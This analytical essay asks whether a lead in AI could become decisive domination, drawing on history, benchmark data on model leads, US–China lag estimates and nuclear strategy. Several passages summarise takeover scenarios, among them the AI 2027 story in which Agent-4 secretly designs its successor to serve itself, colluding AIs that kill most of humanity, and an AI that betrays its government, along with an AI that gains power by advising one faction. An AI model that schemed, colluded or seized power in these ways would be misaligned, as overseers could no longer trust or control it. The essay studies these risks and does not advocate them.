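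Industry explains only part of Britain's empire. The East India Company won its decisive victory in Bengal in 1757, before factories could have made much difference, and most of the soldiers in its army were Indian. Britain also never dominated the other great powers. It needed allies to defeat Napoleon and to fight Russia in the 1850s.

To protect Britain's industrial lead, Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of the spinning machines, and soon built them in Rhode Island. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain. Britain's empire survived for decades after the country lost its industrial lead, so control can outlast the advantage that produced it.

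### Small forces and large empires

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that a group needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He cites three Spanish and Portuguese commanders who conquered much larger societies within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

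The conquistadors had a modest technological lead. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour had mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance of being right.

Many historians give disease and local allies much of the credit for the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population during the war, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that it is a myth that a handful of Spaniards won alone. Kokotajlo himself puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. The myth comes in large part from the conquerors' own accounts, and Gardiner observes in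 *The Aztec Empire* that these recast an exploitative project as a just war.

Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that an AI trying to take over would look for local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. He later said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

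The reply about allies is good if the question is whether an AI could defeat humanity. But it makes the cases poor evidence that technology was decisive, because the Spaniards' most important asset was that the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours already hated the Aztecs. The Aztecs and Incas also knew almost nothing about Spain when the Spaniards arrived, whereas rival governments today watch one another's AI programmes closely.

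Afonso's success was more limited than it looks. He failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea. The Spanish advance also slowed where people had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory until the nineteenth century. But Spain ruled Mexico for three hundred years, an unusually long time for a foreign power.

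### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the economy. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over a long time and change the way many industries work. The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and profiting while it has little competition.

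Ding tests the two theories against the history of three industrial revolutions. The theories make different predictions about when a technology affects growth, whether the rising power leads in invention or in adoption, and whether growth is concentrated in a few industries.

In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could install and adapt machines in ordinary workshops. In the second, Germany dominated the chemical industry, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing and became the leading economy. According to a review quoted by Princeton University Press, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many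 people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to the slower spread of computers through the rest of its economy. He also tests statistically whether countries that train more software engineers adopt computers more widely.

The Japanese case is particularly useful because a study of only successful powers could not show that leading in new industries is not enough. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other differences between the countries, such as the fact that the United States in 1900 also had far more people, land and coal than Britain.

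If AI is like electricity, Ding's theory counts strongly against a single endgame, because it predicts that relative economic power will shift over several decades, with no final victory. The theory doesn't establish which country is ahead. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief agrees that diffusion matters most but argues that China is probably moving faster, citing China's low prices, widely used open models and industrial robots.

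### Does the analogy hold for AI?

The strongest reason to expect AI to break the pattern is that no earlier technology could do research. Microscopes and computers helped researchers, but people still had to do the thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, suggests that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If a century's progress took four years, a lead as long as the four-year atomic monopoly would be like having the weapons of 2045 against an opponent with those of 1945. Even the one-month lag in human spaceflight would equal about two years of progress.

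Bostrom similarly combines his historical lags with acceleration. Suppose an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement.

The nuclear case is a reason for some caution about such calculations. The United States had a working design in July 1945 but needed almost four years to produce enough bombs to fight a war with. Faster research would not have sped up uranium mining or reactor construction to the same degree. Copying a finished AI model is much easier than producing more bombs, but that helps the follower as well as the leader. A rival with enough chips can run a stolen model the same day, whereas Soviet engineers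 had to build an industry to use what Fuchs gave them.

Being first may matter little in itself, because the advantage depends on the gap in capabilities. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes superintelligence as having no discrete threshold, so reaching it a week early would not guarantee supremacy. Similarly, the United States was far more dangerous with 170 nuclear bombs in 1949 than with two in 1945, although it was the only nuclear power for nearly all of that time.

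Bostrom's six technology races, Kokotajlo's three conquests and Ding's three industrial revolutions provide only twelve cases, and in none of them did the leader gain control of the whole world. If the cases were independent and each leader had a 22 percent chance of gaining such control, all twelve would still fail about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the cases are far from independent, since the same two superpowers competed in all six technology races and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done.

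The choice of examples biases the evidence in both directions. Kokotajlo chose conquests that succeeded, but in 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men who had the same steel and horses as Cortés's soldiers, and only four members of the party survived. Bostrom's table contains only technologies that the second superpower eventually built. The absence of any total victory is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if an earlier lead had become total and permanent, no rival states would exist now to race each other.

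Some contests between states within closed regions ended with one winner. Between 230 and 221 BC, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals and unified China, mostly through better organisation rather than any single invention. Its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

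## How long leads in AI have lasted

AI developers have now competed long enough to provide direct evidence about leads between frontier models. The evidence covers less than four years, but it removes the need to argue by analogy from bombs or steam engines.

### Changes of leader on Epoch's index

The most useful series is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI therefore combines the results into one score for each model that has taken at least four benchmarks. It fits each benchmark with a curve of roughly this form:

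expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply results rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Suppose a benchmark has d = 150 and a = 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 gets 50 percent, one with 160 gets 88 percent, and one with 170 gets 98 percent. The second ten points of capability add about a quarter as much to the result as the first ten, so models with similar raw results can differ widely in capability.

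GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. If each new leader had the same chance of leading for 100 days, that chance was probably below about one in six, since otherwise at least one of the 17 would likely have led that long (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05).

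The count of 17 includes some very small changes. Epoch AI counts a model as a new leader if it raises the top score at all, even by an amount well within the margin of error, and scores shift when Epoch adds data. In the data behind one Epoch AI analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February 2026 with a score of 156.6, but in a later edition of the data it scores 155.1 and never takes the lead.

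A new leading model also often comes from the same company as the last one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led in succession from September 2024 to March 2025, and its o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did the same from April to November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for about three weeks in between. OpenAI was therefore ahead for nearly all of those 14 months, although none of its models led for more than 98 days. The endgame claim is about companies and countries, so the seven-week figure understates how long the relevant leads last.

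More companies have been near the top since then. In September 2026, Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra was ahead on mathematics and Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the rival index from Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

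The ranking of these models depended on the test and the budget. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting but was only level with its rivals one setting lower, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, though they found it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

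### How far behind China is

Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail vary widely. Several actually cover open-weight models, used as a stand-in because most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and defence. Inc. Russia reports an estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one by Bloomberg Intelligence that uses LiveBench, a test of questions and puzzles. Alvin Graylin, who has worked in technology in China and the United States for 35 years, gives his own figure in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

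| Estimate from | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models on the index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
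| Graylin | US and Chinese frontier models, spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best US and Chinese results on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3 percent of the score |

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for two Chinese models on cyber tasks, four to seven months, falls within the same range.

The differences are partly due to timing, because the gap is smallest when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

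The size of a measured lead also depends on the benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to compare models from several years on a single set of benchmarks. A follower can seem to have caught up on an old test only because the leader has little room left to improve. Epoch AI also warns that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

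Differences in score don't translate simply into time. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. A month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leader scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. The time a gap represents also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Open-weight models lag by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The lag is shorter than that probably because the frontier rose faster than usual in early 2026.

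Graylin gives no method for his estimate of two to three months, and most estimates with a known method are between four and eight months. It's harder to tell whether the gap is closing. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it shrink from 15 percent to 3 percent during 2026, but only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. But its article is weak evidence of a new trend, because it treats Barry's cyber figure as a measure of general intelligence and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method.

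### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to rediscover a method that it can read about. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives this example and adds that copying goes both ways. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

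Sometimes a follower needs only to know that an approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI published little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1. It scores about 139 on Epoch's index, above o1-mini from September (about 137) but below the full o1 from December (about 143). DeepSeek had passed OpenAI's first public attempt but hadn't caught up.

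Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but this seems to help China less than people often assume. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Still, Moonshot AI's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States, and one well-informed emigrant can be enough to transfer a technology, as when Samuel Slater brought British cotton-spinning methods to America.

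A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation. Graylin replies that nearly all laboratories do this to one another, and that people in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. Both accounts could be right, because a developer can do its own excellent research and still save months by copying answers.

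Neither side measures how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Chinese models seemed to fall further behind after Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, but Chinese companies lost access to rented chips at about the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. A follower can't copy answers before the leader's model gives them, so distillation alone can shorten a lag but can't put the follower ahead.

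The fastest way to catch up would be to steal the model. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach of a major AI company, in which intruders took proprietary data, and think others may have gone undetected. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. Neither gives a case in which a rival state stole a frontier model's trained parameters and ran the model. The recorded lags therefore come mostly from slower kinds of copying, and a successful theft could cut a lag to days.

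### What keeps leaders ahead

Computing power is the most obvious protection for a lead. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Chips are also much harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in chipmaking equipment and stealth aircraft, where an advantage rests on factories and skills that nobody can write down.

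A shortage of chips has slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores almost exactly the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's index and came out eight and a half months later. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computing power, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better methods had by then reduced the computing power needed to reach GPT-5's level, so DeepSeek's result doesn't show that it could have got there first with so few chips.

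Money is concentrated in the same places. Graylin says American technology companies plan to spend more than $800 billion a year on AI, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry, where more than 1,100 language models compete in a price war, could remain unprofitable until 2030. A leader can spend its revenue on chips, train a better model on them and sell that model for more. But open-weight models threaten that revenue. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business, and Graylin says recent Chinese models sell for about a tenth of the price.

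These resources protect the leading American companies as a group much better than they protect any one of them. Several companies can each afford to build a frontier model, which helps explain why the lead passes so often from one company to another but stays in the United States. This record gives little support to the prediction that one company will win for good, and more to the prediction that one country will, since the United States has been ahead throughout, although never by much more than a year.

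### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch AI dates a model by its release, but the company has the model before then. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google's three weeks at the top fell between those dates. So when Google overtook OpenAI in the public record, OpenAI already had some version of a better model, though it may have improved o3 before releasing it.

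Followers hold models back as well. The actual lead is

public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the leader keeps its model for three months before releasing it, and a rival keeps its own for one month and releases it four months after the leader's, the actual lead was six months. Graylin notes that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release, so Chinese developers also have delays.

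Some AI companies restrict certain models to approved customers, but rivals know about these models and roughly what they can do. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is available to any paying customer. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers.

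Public releases therefore probably understate how far ahead the leader is, by weeks or months in the known cases. If a model became more valuable as a researcher than as a product, the revenue lost by holding it back would matter less. The company could then keep its best model internal for much longer, which would make public releases least reliable as a measure of the lead when the lead mattered most.

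### The "no finish line" argument

Several critics conclude from the record that AI competition isn't a race, since nothing marks its end. Kahl thinks this is because the rivals compete in several fields at once. They want to build the best models, control the most computing power, have other countries adopt their technology, and put AI into factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one field doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects American companies to keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world. In Kahl's view, this division became more likely in December 2025, when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

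Graylin, like Ding, puts more weight on adoption. He points out that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. He also doubts that armies benefit much from the newest models. The US military can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work, and according to reports he cites, it planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Suppose one country is seven months ahead in models but takes twelve months to put a model into service, while its rival takes three. The rival's forces will have any given level of capability two months earlier.

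Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a developer that speeds up can bring its rivals closer, because each advance shows them what to copy. They also argue that even an AI able to improve itself would not give a lasting lead. Returns from research usually diminish, and the final limits are likely to be hardware and electricity, so competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But that might be too late if, as in the growth models, a single big jump in research speed had already made the lead very large.

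The argument works well against the *AI Action Plan*, which is mainly about market leadership, since second place in a market is still worth a lot. It works less well against people who expect a decisive threshold. Even in a contest across five fields, superiority in one could decide the outcome if it were great enough to disarm the opponent. China's lead in industrial robots would do little to protect it if an American AI could disable its missiles. Arbel and Tokson themselves call the strategic advantages of superintelligence "potentially enormous", and their main objection to pursuing superintelligence is that nobody knows how to make it safe.

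The lack of a finish line matters even to people who want to slow AI development. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. On most of the estimates above, that would allow a pause of four to eight months. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers from current policy that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better".

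### Short leads before a threshold

The best reply to this evidence is that it comes from before any decisive threshold, since no laboratory had fully automated its research in these years. People who expect such a threshold and people who don't could both have predicted frequent changes of leader up to now, so we can't use those changes to decide who is right.

The record counts against the idea that being first is decisive at any level of capability. OpenAI had the best model for almost a year after GPT-4 came out, but could not stop Anthropic and Google from overtaking it. Since then, no company has led for that long with a public model. If a decisive level of capability exists, it is above that of any model released by November 2026, or someone had reached it in secret and not used it.

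Judging by past leads, the first company to reach such a level might be weeks or a few months ahead of the next American company, and perhaps seven months ahead of China. If automation then made its research ten times as fast, a seven-week lead would give it 70 weeks' worth of progress before the next American company automated its own research, and a seven-month lead would give it almost six years' worth before China did.

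Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's index in November, even though METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up. This suggests that partial automation is not yet widening leads, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI is also automating its research, and the index includes neither company's best unreleased model.

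## Whether an AI lead could be turned into domination

A lead worth six years of research would at first consist of better models and the designs they had produced. To control a rival state, the leader would have to turn those designs into weapons, build them in large numbers, use them without suffering unbearable retaliation, and make the defeated country obey. It would also have to keep control of its own AI throughout, while its rival tried to interrupt the process.

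### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that a country leading in AI could turn its lead into domination. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could do a century of military research in less than a decade. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided bombs and night sights. By his figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

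Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a few months could plausibly be enough.

The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can destroy a conventional army. But the coalition needed more than five months to bring its forces to the region, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that superior technology was so devastating only because Iraqi troops were badly trained and made serious mistakes. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein governed it for twelve years after his defeat.

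The leader also has to build what its AI designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 assessment by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who thought it rather unlikely that any country would quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow.

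*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds the predictions he put dates on more convincing about computing and energy than about what political coalitions would do. That is a problem for the military argument, which depends on how several governments behave under extreme pressure.

### Two endings for one lead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe such a contest month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

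By August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. American companies together have 70 percent and China has 10 percent. DeepCent uses nearly all of China's share. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, even though Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models. AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. At OpenBrain's pace, two months equal about four years of ordinary research (2 × 25 = 50 months).

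The American and Chinese governments now think that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military power. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

In October, a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, which some researchers suspect of pursuing its own goals. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

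In *AI 2027*, if OpenBrain continues the race, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. In November China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Their AI reaches superintelligence in December, but the United States never defeats China. Through 2028 both countries build up huge arsenals on the advice of AIs that are secretly cooperating, and in 2029 they agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one. The new AI inherits its predecessors' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

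So China is still a heavily armed rival more than a year after the United States gets superintelligence. This isn't evidence that the United States could not have won, since the AIs in the story prefer a deal with each other to a war. But even in this ending, where the United States keeps its lead, no state gains lasting control over another.

In the other ending, the United States wins. The committee shuts down Agent-4 and builds a safer model whose reasoning people can follow. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its two-month lead, and by December the two sides are level. Meanwhile the president has given OpenBrain most of the computing power of the other American companies, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. Years later, the Chinese AI betrays its own government, the Communist Party falls, and most countries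 join a world government under American control. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for a podcast, call this outcome an irreversible concentration of power. The United States wins because it has more chips and the Chinese AI betrays its government, after giving up its early lead to make its own AI safer.

In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. This is closer to what has happened so far, with several American companies holding the lead at different times.

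The security scholar Jon Lindsay objects that extrapolations like these look precise but rest on dubious assumptions. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, but gives little argument for such an extreme figure. His argument about war is better. Armed forces have to observe, interpret, decide and act. Machines can increasingly help them observe and act, but somebody still has to judge what the fighting is for and what would count as success. A government that expects AI to supply that judgement may start a war it can't finish. This is a good reason to doubt that military superiority brings political control, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could find a submarine.

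### What a disarming strike would require

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. A state that can still destroy the leader's cities after being attacked has not been defeated, even if its army is weaker. The leader would therefore have to find and destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at about the same time, stop the surviving crews from launching the rest, and shoot down whatever they did launch.

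Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do this. Better sensors and analysis would locate road-mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Swarms of tiny drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. In *AI 2027*, the proposed weapons include a few thousand undersea drones that follow submarines and wait for an order to attack together.

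An attacker trying to destroy a country's mobile launchers would need a very high success rate, because a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. Suppose the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of 99.99 percent per launcher.

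The Gulf War is a much less encouraging precedent for destroying mobile missiles than it was for tanks. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scuds, but a study for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one mobile launcher, as opposed to decoys and ordinary trucks. Satellites, drones and image analysis have improved enormously since then, and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that such advances were making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable. But the coalition was hunting Scuds in open desert, with complete control of the air, against a country with no comparable technology.

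Submarines are harder to find, because sea water blocks light and radio waves within a short distance and a quiet submarine makes little more noise than the ocean around it. An AI could pick out fainter signals than human analysts can, but only if a sensor had recorded them. The leader would first have to put sensors across huge areas of sea, some close to the rival's coast, and the rival would have a good chance of noticing.

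Cutting off the government would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to allow a launch after its leaders were dead. A state that feared decapitation could give its officers similar orders long before its rival's AI was ready.

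That leaves missile defence, for which Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in 2024. Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. More than half were drones, most of which took hours to arrive. Even if a defence did as well against 300 nuclear warheads, about three would get through.

Extra interceptors help if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose 20 warheads survive a first strike, one interceptor is fired at each, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of success. The chance of stopping all 20 is then 12 percent (0.9²⁰). With two interceptors per warhead, it rises to 82 percent (0.99²⁰). But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others of the same design, so even a thousand of them may do little better than one.

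### Whether countermeasures would hold

James Fearon argued in a 2025 RAND collection that countermeasures would defeat such methods. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons easier to protect. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, had developed that idea in a 2023 book, arguing that AI will help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, for example by producing more convincing decoys. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, also doubted that AI would soon give any state enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike.

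The defender has the easier task. It needs only a few of its warheads to survive an attack, and it can protect them with old methods such as extra launchers, tunnels and dummy missiles, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker has to defeat all of these methods at once. China had about 600 nuclear warheads by early 2025 and was building more.

These arguments are strong against the claim that a leader could dominate with AI only somewhat better than its rival's. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner's appeal to entirely new kinds of technology, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that people speculating about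 whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

That is a fair warning against ruling the possibility out, but it gives a government no reason to count on it. If we don't know what a superintelligence could do, we don't know whether it could do this. The leading country could test a new sensor on its own submarines, but the first full trial of a strike on China would be the strike itself. An American president would have to risk dozens of cities on the AI's assurance that the plan would work, when nobody might be able to check the AI's reasoning or motives.

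An AI lead could make nuclear war more likely by raising fears of a disarming strike, even if such a strike would fail. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that doubts its deterrent may be quicker to launch in a crisis, and that a weaker state may let a machine decide whether to launch.

### Economic and cyber routes

A leader might try to dominate without destroying anything. Aschenbrenner thinks automation could raise growth to tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30 percent a year and the other 5 percent, the first is more than eight times as large after ten years (1.3¹⁰ ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 8.5). It could afford far more weapons and allies. But ten years is much longer than any lead in AI so far, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can still refuse to obey a rich one,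 as North Korea does.

Cyberattacks are faster, because they need no new factories. An AI that is far better than the defender's at finding software flaws might disable much of a country's communications, transport and military logistics in hours. But the effects might not last, because the victim can disconnect systems, restore them from backups and fix the flaws. To take control of the country, the attacker would need forces ready to act while the systems were down, and the attack would also have to disable the victim's nuclear forces.

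Anthony Aguirre considers such routes in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*. He expects military and cyber power to lead to war, and he calls the hope that an AI could persuade rivals to stop "magical thinking". He dismisses persuasion too quickly, given how much of politics consists of it. But persuading a government to give up its independence is much harder than persuading a voter to change candidates.

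### Attacks before the threshold

A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to act early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a proposal for deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, the others would sabotage its project. They might start by covertly interfering with training runs, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, launch missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from making the bid.

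If the threat works, no one can keep a lead long enough for it to become decisive, even if superintelligence itself would be decisive. But the threat could fail in several ways.

To stop a bid for domination, a rival has to notice it in time. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the photographs don't show whether the AI inside is rapidly improving itself or answering customers' questions. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only four months after the first AI that outperforms human researchers at all AI research. A government might spend most of that time debating its intelligence reports.

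Sabotage also has to do lasting damage, and the victim can keep copies of its model elsewhere and move the work there. If the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent, China could destroy half of America's and still have less than a third as much as the United States had left. The threat is therefore less frightening for the country with more data centres, which is also the one most likely to be ahead.

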